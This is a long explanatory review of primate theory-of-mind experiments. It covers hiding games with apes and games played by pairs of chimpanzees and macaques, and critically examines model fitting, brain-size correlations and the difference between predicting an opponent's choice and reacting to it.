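An ape that uses cooperative influence learning tends to repeat its choice, because it expects a helpful caregiver to put the food where it last searched. The 0-ToM program predicts this and puts the food in the other hand.

Suppose an ape searches left on the first trial, when neither the ape nor the program has any expectations. The program now estimates a 60% chance that the ape will search left again, so it puts the food on the left only 27% of the time. The table compares how a belief learner and a cooperative influence learner would do on the second trial, with the illustrative settings from the previous section (learning rates of 0.2, β = 5 and λ = 2).

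| Result of searching left | Belief learner: searches left again | Belief learner: wins | Cooperative influence learner: searches left again | Cooperative influence learner: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the food | 73% | 39% | 97% | 28% |
| Found the stone | 27% | 61% | 82% | 35% |

The first search succeeds half the time, so on average the belief learner wins 50% of second trials and the cooperative influence learner wins 32%. The influence learner's mistake is clearest after a loss, when it will probably search the same hand again.

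These settings exaggerate the effect. *Reading Other Minds* reports that the animals' win rates against the 0-ToM and 1-ToM programs were close to or slightly below 50%, so any such tendency in real apes must have been weaker or less consistent. But the example shows how a species with a more sophisticated rule can win less food. The apes had the largest brains and were the most likely to use a rule that depends on the caregiver's intentions, and they seem to have been wrong about those intentions.

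The researchers chose competitive opponents because they expected competition to make the models easiest to tell apart, and they came to the cooperative interpretation only after seeing the results. A good test of this interpretation would be a version in which the caregiver actually tried to match the ape's choices. If apes assume the caregiver is helping, they should then do better than monkeys instead of worse.

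### Whether the apes treated the caregiver as an opponent

The caregivers fed these animals every day, which may be why the apes expected help. The training could have encouraged the same expectation, because the caregivers showed the animals the food and then handed it over. Only the game, with its pretend eating, gave the animals a reason to see the caregivers as rivals.

The researchers accept that this was probably unavoidable with familiar people, but they argue that it did not stop the animals from understanding the task. The animals beat the biased program, so they knew that their choice determined whether they got food. They also lost to the 0-ToM and 1-ToM programs more often than chance, so their choices were consistent enough for those programs to exploit.

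This is good evidence that the animals were not confused or inattentive, but it does not show that they were thinking about the caregiver. An ape could learn that food is usually in one hand and habitually repeat its choices without forming any view of what the person wants.

The team's human experiment addressed this problem by presenting the same game both as hide and seek and as a casino game, and *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* did the same with 24 autistic adults and 24 others. The primates played only with caregivers. If an ape switched from influence learning to a simpler rule when a machine dispensed the food, that would be much better evidence that its usual rule was about the caregiver.

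### General learning ability

Species may also differ in memory, attention or speed of learning. With enough practice, an animal could learn to respond to a program without attributing any thoughts to the caregiver. The researchers agree that this is possible in principle, because a weighted sum of both players' past choices can reproduce the behaviour of k-ToM programs with up to about 80% accuracy.

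The researchers give three reasons for doubting that differences in general learning ability explain their results. All the animals had to reach the same standard in training. The influence of past trials faded at about the same rate in every species, which suggests that they all remembered a similar number of trials but used them differently. And species that seemed more sophisticated won less often, whereas better general learners should have won more often.

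The last reason is the most persuasive, at least against the idea that apes simply learned the programs' patterns better. The training standard was low, since an animal could pass by briefly remembering which hand held the food. The similar rates of fading are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an experiment with so few animals could easily miss a real difference in memory.

### The orangutans

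Orangutans were less likely than the other apes to fit a theory-of-mind model, although their brains are about as large as chimpanzees'. One of the seven orangutans had characteristic signs of Down syndrome, and her probability of fitting such a model was zero. Without her, the orangutans' average probability was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.14. If the comparison included all seven, the average would be about 0.44.

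The researchers note that the orangutans came from different zoos, so the result is unlikely to reflect one group's peculiarities, and that the few studies testing theory of mind in orangutans have conflicting findings. They also think the orangutans' position below the other apes but above most of the monkeys and lemurs is consistent with their place in the primate family tree. Leaving out the unusual animal did not change the study's overall conclusions. Even without her, the orangutans' result is almost exactly 0.5, which provides no evidence for or against theory of mind.

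### How strong the link with brain size is

Across the seven species, the average probability of fitting a theory-of-mind model correlated significantly with brain volume (0.75, p = 0.03) but not with group size (−0.22, p = 0.69). When the researchers analyzed both together, only brain volume was a significant predictor (p = 0.047). They concluded that the evolution of theory of mind depended more on general mental capacity than on the demands of living in large groups.

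Seven species are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 among seven points runs from about zero to 0.96. The p-value of 0.03 corresponds to a one-sided test, which checks only whether larger brains go with more theory of mind. A two-sided test gives about 0.05. The direct comparison between the two hypotheses was weaker still, as brain volume predicted the species' averages only marginally better than group size did (p = 0.07).

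Much of the correlation comes from the difference between apes and the other species. Within each of these two groups, brain volume predicts the probability poorly. Mangabeys have the largest brains of the monkeys and lemurs but the lowest probability of all, and gorillas have much larger brains than chimpanzees but a lower probability. Apes also differ from monkeys in many ways besides brain volume, and the three ape species are closely related, so they are not fully independent examples. After the researchers adjusted for ancestry, the correlation remained significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04).

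They also checked whether their choice of measurements affected the results. Gorillas have a relatively small neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports much of its complex processing, so total brain volume might overstate their mental capacity. Using the relative size of the neocortex gave the same result. Orangutans' group size is hard to measure because they may belong to loose communities about ten times as large as the groups people usually see them in. Adjusting their group size for this made little difference.

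The researchers acknowledge that their sample of about five animals per species was small, but say it was large for the field. They also find it remarkable that they detected the effect with so few animals. This is little reassurance, because small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Settling the matter would take more species, especially large-brained monkeys and apes that live in groups of different sizes.

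*Reading Other Minds* treated each animal as either a 0-ToM or a competitive 1-ToM player and found no clear link between a species' chance of being 1-ToM and its brain volume or group size. For a species with an even chance of being 1-ToM, a brain one standard deviation larger would change that chance to 44% (90% interval: 24% to 66%), and a group one standard deviation larger would change it to 55% (33% to 75%).

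The re-analysis does not refute the original result. It used only the games against the 0-ToM program and left out influence learning and all the cooperative models, so it could not detect the rule that had best described the apes. Its estimates also depend heavily on its starting assumptions. The 90% interval for either effect was 24% to 76% before any data were included, and the data narrowed it only slightly.

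Other kinds of experiment suggest that the role of brain size is more complicated. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave a standard set of 16 tasks to three lemur species and compared the results with those of two ape species and two monkey species. The lemurs did worse on tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, but about as well on social ones. Mouse lemurs have brains of 1.6 cm³, yet they chose correctly on 71% of trials in a task about a person's intentions, where guessing would give 50%.

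Fichtel and colleagues tested larger samples than the hiding game study did, including up to 27 ring-tailed lemurs. Their results count against a simple rule that bigger brains bring better social skills. But some of the social tasks were not demanding tests of theory of mind, and none of the lemurs followed a person's gaze significantly more often than in control trials. No lemur solved the social learning task, so the researchers left it out of the species comparison. An animal could do well on the remaining tasks even if it learned about an opponent in a simple way.

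The hiding-game researchers accept that group size may also be a poor measure of social complexity. Schwob and colleagues compared 60 rhesus macaques with 40 Barbary macaques, which live in groups of similar size but are much more tolerant of one another. The two species did about equally well on tests of following gaze and of understanding knowledge and goals, although individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across all the social tests combined. Performance on each test therefore differed little between the species, despite a large difference in how competitive their social lives are. This does not support the Machiavellian hypothesis, but it does not support brain size as the explanation either, since the two species have brains of similar size.

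### Whether influence learning counts as theory of mind

The main result for apes depends on counting influence learning as a form of theory of mind. Unlike a 1-ToM player, an influence learner relies on a rule of thumb about how its opponent will react. If the researchers had grouped influence learning with the simpler models, the estimated probabilities that apes used theory of mind would have been much lower.

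The researchers call influence learning a precursor of theory of mind, or "proto-ToM", because, unlike 0-ToM, it depends on what the opponent wants. They accept that an influence learner cannot realise that its opponent might be using theory of mind too.

This seems a fair description of the model, but less clearly of the apes. To show that the apes considered the caregiver's intentions, the experiment would need to vary those intentions and find that the apes' choices changed accordingly. The apes behaved throughout as if the caregiver was helping, even though all the programs that adapted to them were competitive. An animal with a fixed tendency to repeat its choices would behave in much the same way.

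All ten models allowed for a lasting preference for one hand, but none included a tendency to repeat the last choice, whichever hand it was. The researchers checked that their method could tell the ten models apart, but this check could not show whether a model outside the ten would have done better. The signs in the printed formula for influence learning also do not match the standard derivation, which makes the meaning of the 50% figure even less certain.

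Researchers also disagree more broadly about using levels of recursion, as in "I believe that you believe", to rank species. *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025) argues that the evidence is weak for the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's claim that human social sophistication comes from ever higher levels. This criticism is not aimed at the hiding game, but it affects how much weight to give the gap between apes and people. People's choices in the game fit models with more levels, but that does not show that those levels make human social life more sophisticated.

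## What happens when both players are live animals

In nearly all the animal experiments described so far, a computer program made the opponent's choices, even when a caregiver carried them out. When two animals play each other, both are learning at once, and each may also be able to watch the other. An animal might therefore predict more against a live opponent than against a program. It might also predict less, because it doesn't need to guess if it can see its opponent move.

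### Prediction and reaction

Predicting a choice means expecting it before there is any sign of it, whereas reacting means responding to a movement the other player has already begun. A football goalkeeper who dives left because a striker usually shoots that way is predicting, while one who dives after the ball has left the striker's foot is reacting. Both may make the same save, so prediction can't be distinguished from reaction using only a record of who went where. Timing can help, because a reaction comes a few tenths of a second after the movement that prompts it. Researchers can also hide the movement and see whether the animal still responds correctly. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a review of brain recordings, similarly distinguishes neurons that represent an action while another individual performs it from neurons that anticipate an action before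 it happens.

The table lists the main games that researchers have used with pairs of live animals.

| Game | Animals | Type of game | What a player can see of the other's choice before committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies and variants | Chimpanzees | Pure conflict | Nothing on the screen |
| Penalty shot | Macaques | Pure conflict | Every movement of the ball or bar |
| Chicken | Macaques | Conflict and coordination | The direction of the other's joystick, on half the rounds |
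| See-through screen | Macaques | Conflict and coordination | The other's reaching hand |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Macaques | Conflict and coordination | Nothing |

In the last three games, the players want different things, but both can gain by coordinating their choices. An animal may anticipate the other player's choice in these games without trying to outwit that player, so the results may not apply to purely competitive games.

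### Chimpanzees playing one another

Martin and colleagues studied chimpanzee mothers playing against their offspring. The two sat at right angles to each other in a booth, each facing a touch panel, and pressed left or right. After both had chosen, the winner got food and each chimpanzee saw what the other had picked.

The animals played ordinary matching pennies, a version with unequal rewards, and an inspection game. Only the matcher's rewards changed between games. If the matcher's reward for matching on the left is three times its reward for matching on the right, the mismatcher should go right 75% of the time, as in the earlier example. If it is four times as large, the mismatcher should go right 80% of the time.

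| Game | Mismatcher goes right, equilibrium | Mismatcher goes right, chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 50% | 50% |
| Unequal matching pennies | 75% | 73% |
| Inspection game | 80% | 79% |

The matchers stayed near half and half on average, as the theory also predicts.

Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the inspection game under similar conditions. Like the chimpanzees, they did not know their opponent's payoffs at the start and could not talk. Their choices were 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The people played 400 rounds and the chimpanzees played many more, but the chimpanzees were also closer to equilibrium over their first 400.

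Martin and colleagues suggest that human ancestors may have lost some ability to track opponents as their brains specialised for language. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the chimpanzees were relatives and had used touch panels in other experiments, whereas the people were strangers. However, kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive, and the two human groups played alike even though one was unpaid and the other played for a lot of money.

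Two animals could reach these frequencies without reasoning about each other. Suppose a match on the left earns the matcher 3 units of reward, a match on the right earns it 1, and the mismatcher starts by choosing each side half the time. Going left then earns the matcher 1.5 units on average and going right earns 0.5, so a matcher that learns from its rewards starts to choose left more often. If it goes left 80% of the time, the mismatcher wins 80% of the time by going right and 20% by going left, so it shifts to the right. Once the mismatcher goes right more than 75% of the time, right becomes the better choice for the matcher, which shifts back. The two may keep cycling around the equilibrium, but their averages over many rounds can still fall close to it.

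Averages can also hide odd behaviour in single sessions. In a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, a player favoured one side of the panel so strongly that Martin and colleagues excluded the session when fitting a learning model. In the rest, the chimpanzees had a higher learning rate than people (p = 0.04), and the model predicted their choices better. The model was a form of fictitious play. Martin and colleagues compared it with a model that had no learning, but not with reward learning, which makes very similar predictions when there are only two options. The result is therefore good evidence that the chimpanzees responded to earlier rounds, but not that they did so by tracking their opponent.

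The chimpanzees probably weren't copying each other's visible movements. Matchers chose faster than mismatchers, but they should have been slower if they were waiting to see where their opponents reached. The chimpanzees did not also play against a computer, so the experiment can't show whether a live opponent made any difference.

### The penalty-shot game

A competitive game in which both players can see every move is closer to a chase or a fight. *Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction* (Iqbal, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a video game that two macaques play with joysticks. The shooter steers a puck from the left of the screen towards a line on the right, and the goalie slides a bar up and down to block it. The shooter gets juice if the puck reaches the line, and the goalie does if it hits the bar. The goalie tries to match the puck's height and the shooter tries to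 avoid a match, so the game is matching pennies with a long series of moves in each round. Four monkeys played 59,884 rounds over 120 sessions.

The models in earlier sections assume a single choice per round, so they don't suit this game. Iqbal and colleagues instead assume that, at every moment, each player is steering towards some point on the screen, which they call a goal (here, a "target", to avoid confusion with the goal line). They work backwards from the movements to the target. In its simplest form, the steering rule is

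joystick tilt = tanh(κ(g − y))

Here g is the height of the target, y is the player's current height, and κ sets how hard the player steers. The tanh function keeps the tilt between −1 and 1, the joystick's limits. If the screen runs from −1 to 1, κ is 2, and the target is 0.2 above the bar, the goalie tilts the joystick 38% of the way up. A joystick at full tilt is harder to interpret because it is consistent with any target beyond a certain distance. Iqbal and colleagues dealt with this by penalising targets far outside the visible area.

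The target itself moves during a round. A neural network takes the positions and velocities of both players and calculates which places on the screen are likely to attract the target, and how strongly. If a place μ attracts it with strength λ, then on average

new g = (old g + λμ) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the goalie's target is at 0 and the puck swerves upwards, so that the network now puts the attraction at 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the target moves to 0.2 in the next time step. With λ = 0.1, it moves only to about 0.05. Each step also includes some random variation.

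These targets were better predictors of who would win than the players' current speed or gaze direction. Iqbal and colleagues also counted how many times a player's strategy changed within a round. Changing strategy more often helped shooters but not goalies, perhaps because a goalie has to follow the shooter's moves instead of choosing its own.

The "goals" are targets that the researchers inferred, so they don't show that the monkeys worked out each other's intentions. In the model, a goalie's target depends on where the puck is and how fast it is moving, so a goalie that only reacted to the puck would fit the model too.

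### How much a goalie reacts and how much it predicts

In a 2023 preprint, *Neuronal mechanisms of dynamic strategic competition*, Jiang, McDonald and colleagues measured reactions in a similar game. The ball crosses the screen at a constant speed, and the kicker can only move it up or down. Two macaques played 11,400 rounds against each other, and 151 pairs of people played 7,550.

With the settings used for human players, a small difference in the goalie's reaction time can decide whether the kicker scores. A round lasted 1.92 seconds. The ball moved up or down at 600 pixels a second and the bar at 666, and the kicker scored if the ball finished more than 165 pixels from the centre of the bar. If both stay on the midline until the kicker makes a final move at 1.34 seconds, the human median, the ball travels 348 pixels in the remaining 0.58 seconds. A goalie that responds after 0.32 seconds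 moves the bar 173 pixels, leaving a gap of 175, and the kicker scores. Responding after 0.30 seconds instead would move the bar 186 pixels and reduce the gap to 162, which is close enough to save the shot.

The median reaction time to the final move was 0.32 seconds for people and 0.40 seconds for the monkeys. The timing of the two players' last moves was enough to predict the winner in 67% of the monkeys' rounds. Much of the goalie's skill in this game is therefore reacting quickly.

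Goalies also showed signs of predicting the kicker's moves. They won more often in rounds where they did not respond to the kicker's last move, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that they had correctly anticipated it. But some of these goalies may already have been in the right place, with no need to respond.

The link between one round and the next is better evidence of prediction. Kickers tended to repeat a path that had just scored, and the goalie's path in the current round was related to the kicker's path in the previous one. The goalie can't have been reacting to that earlier path, because it was no longer on the screen. But habit might explain the link, since a goalie that saves a shot by moving up and then moves up again is also following the kicker's previous path.

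Jiang and colleagues also modelled when each monkey would move. The best predictors were mostly about the player itself, such as its position and the time since its last move. The opponent's position mattered more to goalies than to kickers. Given one moment when a monkey moved and one when it did not, the models picked the one with the move 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the models on moments from the same rounds, and neighbouring moments are very alike.

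### Live, recorded and computer opponents

Jiang and colleagues' experiment also includes the most direct comparison between live and artificial opponents. The monkeys played in five settings.

| Opponent | Reacts to the player | Another monkey in view |
|---|---|---|
| Live monkey in the same room | Yes | Yes |
| Live monkey in another room | Yes | No |
| Recording of earlier play, with a "decoy" monkey opposite | No | Yes |
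| Recording of earlier play, with an empty chair opposite | No | No |
| Program that moves in a straight line | No | No |

The monkeys won more and changed direction less against the three opponents that did not react. Their play against a live monkey in another room was indistinguishable from their play face to face. Their behavior depended on whether the opponent responded to them, not on whether they could see another animal.

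This does not mean the monkeys predicted more when the opponent was live. A kicker has less reason to change direction if the bar never follows the ball, and a monkey could notice this by watching the screen. The program was also far less demanding than those in the matching pennies experiments, because it moved the bar to a random height and learned nothing about the monkey. Comparing a live monkey with a program that looked for patterns in its opponent's choices would be more informative.

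A live rival can also affect how hard an animal tries. In *Egalitarian reward contingency in competitive games and primate prefrontal neuronal activity*, Hosokawa and Watanabe (2015) had pairs of Japanese macaques race to shoot each other's gun turret on a screen. The turrets did not move during a round, so the game required speed and aim but little prediction. In an earlier study, the same researchers had found that monkeys were more motivated when playing against a rival than when playing alone.

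In the 2015 experiment, the background colour showed the monkeys whether only the winner would get juice, both would, or neither would. The monkeys shot most accurately when only the winner got juice, so they seem to have cared about winning mainly as a way to get it. Recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex support this interpretation. Of 257 neurons, 91 responded to the presence or absence of a reward, but only 21 responded to winning or losing itself. If monkeys play better against a live rival, researchers therefore need to check that the monkeys are not just trying harder.

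Jiang and colleagues temporarily silenced part of the brain by injecting a drug called muscimol into the middle of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain where many neurons respond to faces and bodies. The two monkeys swapped roles every 50 rounds, so a general loss of effort should have affected both roles. Instead, the treated monkey won less often as goalie (p = 0.007) and, if anything, slightly more often as kicker (p = 0.052).

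Treated goalies changed direction less and made less use of the kicker's earlier rounds. Treated kickers relied more on win-stay/lose-switch. The area therefore seems to help monkeys respond to an opponent during a round and from one round to the next. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between firing and behaviour, but it comes from only two animals. Jiang and colleagues do not strongly claim that either the monkeys or the people used theory of mind in this game.

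### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets little, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets a lot, and if both go straight they crash. *Neuronal Correlates of Strategic Cooperation in Monkeys* (Ong, Madlon-Kay and Platt, 2021) added a reason to cooperate, because if both monkeys swerved, their cars together pushed aside a bar and released extra juice. The table gives typical rewards in tokens, each worth 0.02 millilitres of juice, with monkey A's reward first.

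| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 13, 13 | 3, 28 |
| A goes straight | 28, 3 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that B will swerve. Swerving is worth 13p + 3(1 − p) to A, and going straight is worth 28p. The two are equal when p is one sixth, so A should go straight only if it thinks B is more likely than that to swerve. On a quarter of rounds, cooperation paid more than going straight. If the 13 and 28 change places, for example, swerving is worth 28p + 3(1 − p) and going straight is worth 13p. Swerving is then better whatever B does, so A doesn't need to predict B's choice.

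The monkeys also did not need to predict each other's choices on half the rounds, because moving dots in each car showed which way the other monkey was holding its joystick. On the other half, the dots moved randomly. The monkeys could change their minds for up to four seconds. Their choices agreed with the equilibrium on 91% of rounds when the dots were informative and 69% when they were not. They evidently relied heavily on seeing what the other was about to do, but they still avoided most crashes without that information.

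Ong and colleagues fitted a model that combines reward learning, a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices, and the expected payoffs calculated above. The model adds these three influences together with separate weights and converts the total into a probability of swerving. To calculate the expected payoffs, the monkey needs an estimate of p, which the full model takes from the rewards on display:

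p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bD)))

D is the payoff for cooperating minus the payoff for going straight. The number a is the other monkey's general tendency to swerve, and b measures how strongly its choices follow the payoffs. After each round, the monkey corrects both:

new a = a + η(o − p)

new b = b + η(o − p)D

Here o is 1 if the other monkey swerved and 0 if it went straight, and η is a learning rate. Ong and colleagues call o − p the "strategic prediction error".

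Suppose a = 0, b = 0.1 and η = 0.01. With the payoffs in the table, D is −15 and p is 0.18. Going straight is slightly better, worth 5.1 tokens compared with 4.8 for swerving. If the other monkey then goes straight, b rises to 0.127 and p falls to 0.13. Going straight is now worth 3.6 tokens and swerving 4.3, so the monkey should swerve next time. In a round where cooperation pays 28 and going straight pays 13, the higher b also raises the estimated chance that the other monkey will swerve from 82% to 87%, because the other monkey now seems to follow the payoffs more closely.

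The full model fit the choices better than a model with reward learning and payoffs but no learned or payoff-based estimate of p. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, a relative of the Bayesian one, was 783 points better on average. This is strong statistical evidence because there were so many rounds, but the improvement was only 0.0313 points per round. Ignoring the penalty for parameters, this means the full model gave each actual choice a probability only about 1.6% higher in relative terms.

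Simple reward learning had almost no weight in the fitted model. This differs greatly from the results in matching pennies, but here the payoffs changed from round to round and were visible on the screen. A monkey that ignored them and repeated whatever choice had been rewarded in the previous round would have done badly.

In one place Ong and colleagues describe their best model as recursive, but its equations do not include what the other monkey believes about the player. They predict the other monkey's choice only from the payoffs and its past behaviour, so the model is a richer form of belief learning. The player may not even have needed to think about what the other monkey wanted. Both animals always had the same payoffs, so the player could have learned that the other car tends to swerve when the pile of tokens at the side is large, just as it might learn any other visual cue.

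The monkeys also played against recordings of earlier sessions, with or without a decoy monkey sitting opposite. They looked at a live monkey's face more than at a decoy's early in the round, and the rates of crashing and cooperation differed at the start of sessions. These differences often disappeared within ten rounds, and the full model described play against all three kinds of opponent about equally well. The monkeys apparently predicted a recording's choices in much the same way as a live opponent's.

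Jiang and colleagues found a larger difference between live and recorded opponents, probably because players in the penalty game respond to each other continuously. In the game of chicken, a real monkey's recorded choices still include more swerves when the reward for cooperation is high, so a model of that monkey's behaviour remains useful.

Rank may matter more than whether the opponent is live. In all four pairs, adding learning from prediction errors to the model improved it more for the lower-ranking monkey. Ong and colleagues suggest that subordinates pay closer attention to changes in a dominant monkey's behaviour, but four pairs drawn from five monkeys are too few to be confident of this.

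The researchers recorded from 448 neurons in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus, which Jiang and colleagues later silenced, and 528 in the anterior cingulate gyrus, near the midline of the brain. While the monkeys were deciding, the firing of 14% to 18% of neurons varied with the model's estimate of what the other player would do. That estimate depends partly on the payoffs on the screen, so some of these neurons may have been responding to the payoffs themselves.

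The two areas differed more after the outcome. In the superior temporal sulcus, 38% of neurons distinguished rewards earned by cooperating from other rewards, compared with 20% in the cingulate gyrus. Neurons that responded selectively to pictures of faces or bodies were no more likely than others to carry this kind of information, so the activity was not just a response to seeing the other monkey.

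### Playing through a see-through screen

In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* (2023), Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues seated two players face to face with a transparent touchscreen between them. Each reached for a red or a blue target. The researchers had trained one player to prefer red and the other blue, but both earned more if they picked the same colour. The rewards are below, with player A's first.

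| | B picks red | B picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| A picks red (A's favourite) | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A picks blue (B's favourite) | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

All nine macaque pairs learned simple ways to coordinate. Five settled on one colour, which in each case was the faster monkey's favourite, and four settled on one side of the screen. Ten of the 19 human pairs took turns instead, so each player got their favourite about half the time. When a pair always picks the same colour, neither monkey needs to predict or watch the other.

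The researchers paired two monkeys with a person who switched colour about every 20 rounds, to test whether the monkeys could follow a player that varied its choices. At first, each monkey kept choosing its own favourite colour. Over several sessions, they learned to switch with the person, and they slowed down when the person was choosing the colour they didn't like. In one session, a monkey acted about 260 milliseconds after the person in those rounds, but at almost the same time as the person when the person chose the monkey's favourite.

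The researchers then put an opaque barrier over part of the screen for about a third of a session, so the monkeys could see the person's face but not the reaching hand. Both monkeys went back to choosing mostly their own favourite, although the person kept switching as before, which showed that the monkeys had been reacting to the hand rather than predicting the choice.

The person's choices would have been easy to predict because they came in blocks of 20 rounds. A monkey that copied the person's last choice would have been wrong only once per block. Over two blocks it would have earned 19 rewards of 4, 19 of 3, one of 2 and one of 1, an average of 3.4 units a round. Always choosing its own favourite earned 3 units a round. The basic belief learner described earlier could have made this gain without representing the person's thoughts.

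Macaques can use an opponent's past choices, as the monkeys in the rock-paper-scissors experiments did. The two monkeys here had learned the task with the hand in view and had little time to adapt to the barrier. Even so, the result shows that a live opponent can reduce the need for prediction, and researchers could easily mistake skilled watching for foresight.

When the two trained monkeys played each other again, they sometimes took turns. The faster one chose its favourite colour and the slower one followed. Moeller and colleagues used the difference in timing to estimate how likely each monkey was to have seen the other's move before acting. In the session with the clearest turn-taking, this estimate correlated with following at 0.64 for one monkey and 0.65 for the other. When the researchers averaged the data over eight rounds, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.91, but averaging tends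 to raise correlations because it removes much of the variation between single rounds. People's turn-taking depended much less on who moved first, and the faster player often initiated the switch to the slower player's favourite.

### Neurons that anticipate a hidden choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward in a single round whatever the other player does, so a player that cares only about the current round doesn't need to predict the other's choice. But both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Prediction becomes useful when the same two players meet repeatedly and cooperating now may encourage cooperation later.

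Haroush and Williams (2015) recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex while pairs of macaques played the prisoner's dilemma (*Neuronal prediction of opponent's behavior during cooperative social interchange in primates*). Tian and Uchida (2015) explain in their commentary, *Monkeys in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that some neurons' activity reflected the other monkey's choice before the recorded monkey could have known it. These neurons can't have been reacting to a visible choice, unlike those that follow the ball or bar in the penalty game.

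The review *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* reports that disrupting the area with electrical stimulation made mutual cooperation less common. According to Haroush and Williams, the stimulation did not affect the monkeys' decisions when no outcome could benefit both. The area may therefore matter for using a prediction to cooperate, but not necessarily for playing a game like matching pennies.

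The neurons may have predicted the other monkey's choices from earlier rounds alone. Science News' *Brain cells predict opponent's move in game-playing monkeys* (2015) describes them as keeping track of the other monkey's past behaviour. Moeller and colleagues point out that the monkeys mostly defected, but cooperated with each other more often than chance, especially after a round in which both had cooperated. A neuron that registered only the last outcome would therefore have predicted the next choice to some extent. Haroush and Williams also found that the neurons' combined activity predicted the other monkey's choice nearly as well as statistical methods based on the animals' behaviour.

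## What a fitted model can and cannot show

To reach many of the conclusions so far, researchers fitted several models to an animal's choices, found the one that predicted them best, and inferred that the animal chooses in roughly that way. This inference fails if two models make the same predictions, or if the animal's real method was not among the models compared.

### Models that make the same choices

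*Reading wild minds* describes win-stay/lose-switch as almost identical to reward learning with a learning rate of 1. At that rate, the value of each hand is the result of the last search there, so the two rules differ only when the last search of each hand had the same result. Suppose an ape has just searched the left hand and found the stone. If its last search of the right hand found food, both rules predict that it will choose the right hand next. If that search also found the stone, both hands have the same value under reward learning, which predicts a random choice, while win-stay/lose-switch still predicts the right hand.

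Reward learning and belief learning can be even closer. Take the reward-learning model that Lee and colleagues fitted to their monkeys, with its memory α and its changes Δ1 after a win and Δ2 after a loss. Let c be the monkey's choice and o the computer's, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Since c and o are equal after a win and opposite after a loss, one can write U, the value of right minus the value of left, as

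new U = αU + c(Δ1 + Δ2)/2 + o(Δ1 − Δ2)/2

U is therefore a weighted sum of both players' past choices, in which older choices count less. The weight on c measures how strongly the monkey repeats itself, and the weight on o measures how strongly it copies the computer. For monkey E against the random opponent, these weights were 1.59 and 0.44. Describing this monkey as learning from juice would give the same predictions as describing it as mostly repeating itself and slightly copying the computer.

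If Δ2 is the negative of Δ1, the weight on the monkey's own choices is zero. For example, a reward learner with α = 0.8, Δ1 = 1 and Δ2 = −1 has exactly the same probability of going right in every round as a belief learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and β = 5, so no amount of matching pennies data could distinguish the two.

The same problem arises outside competitive games. *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* describes mice choosing between two ports that delivered water with changing probabilities. The researchers built three models of these choices, based on logistic regression, reward learning and Bayesian inference with a tendency to repeat choices, and showed that they were mathematically equivalent.

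The k-ToM models are only slightly easier to distinguish from a simple rule. A weighted sum of both players' past choices can reproduce up to about 80% of a k-ToM program's choices. In a 60-trial session, that is up to about 48 choices, so the evidence for k-ToM would have to come from the remaining dozen or more. Real animals also choose somewhat randomly, which makes those few choices harder to interpret.

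### Confusion analysis

Wilson and Collins recommend a simulation check called a confusion analysis, which measures how often model comparison picks the model that produced the simulated choices.

When influence learners are rare, a model comparison that classifies most simulated animals correctly can still be wrong about most of the real animals it labels as influence learners. Suppose the comparison correctly identifies 80% of simulated reward learners, mistakes the other 20% for influence learners, and correctly identifies 90% of simulated influence learners. In a real group of 90 reward learners and 10 influence learners, it would label 18 of the reward learners and 9 of the influence learners as influence learners. Two thirds of the animals with that label would then be reward learners.

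The ten models in *Reading wild minds* passed this check. But every simulated animal follows one of the ten, so the correct model is always among the candidates. If a real animal uses a rule that none of them describes, the comparison will still favor whichever of the ten fits its choices best.

None of the ten models the researchers compared included a simple habit of repeating choices. Repetition was stronger in species with larger brains, so cooperative influence learning may have fit the apes' choices best partly because it stood in for this habit. The researchers argue that a bias in their method is unlikely to explain their results, because it would have had to favour sophisticated models in apes and simple ones in monkeys and lemurs, but omitting the habit could have had that effect. They could check this by simulating animals that have the habit and counting how often influence learning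 fits best.

Another useful check is to simulate the game with the best-fitting model and compare its choices with the animal's. A model can fit the animal's choices better than the other models and still fail to reproduce an obvious feature of its play, which would show that the model is missing something.

### Information in the monkeys' records

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a list of models in advance. Harré used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A choice between two equally likely options contains one bit of information. A clue that predicts such a choice correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 73% of the time provides only 0.16. The measure can detect any form of relationship between a monkey's next choice and the previous round.

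Harré calculated the total information that the previous round provided about each monkey's next choice, using a moving window of 500 rounds. Against algorithm 1, this total rose over time, and for one monkey it approached the maximum of one bit. Against algorithm 2, it fell. The best single predictor of a monkey's next choice against algorithm 1 was whether the monkey had just won. The monkey's own last choice provided little information, and the computer's last choice had no consistent relationship with the monkey's next one.

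Harré concludes that the records support reward learning and contain no clear evidence of win-stay/lose-switch. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis by Soltani and colleagues, in which monkeys playing against algorithm 1 followed win-stay/lose-switch on average 63% to 73% of the time. A monkey whose next choice depended only on whether it had won would follow it about half the time. A monkey that always follows win-stay/lose-switch copies the computer's last choice, so that choice predicts the monkey's next one perfectly. Knowing only that the monkey won would not help, because it could have won on either side. The conflict might come from how the records were coded in the two analyses, since exchanging the computer's choices and the monkey's rewards would turn one result into the other.

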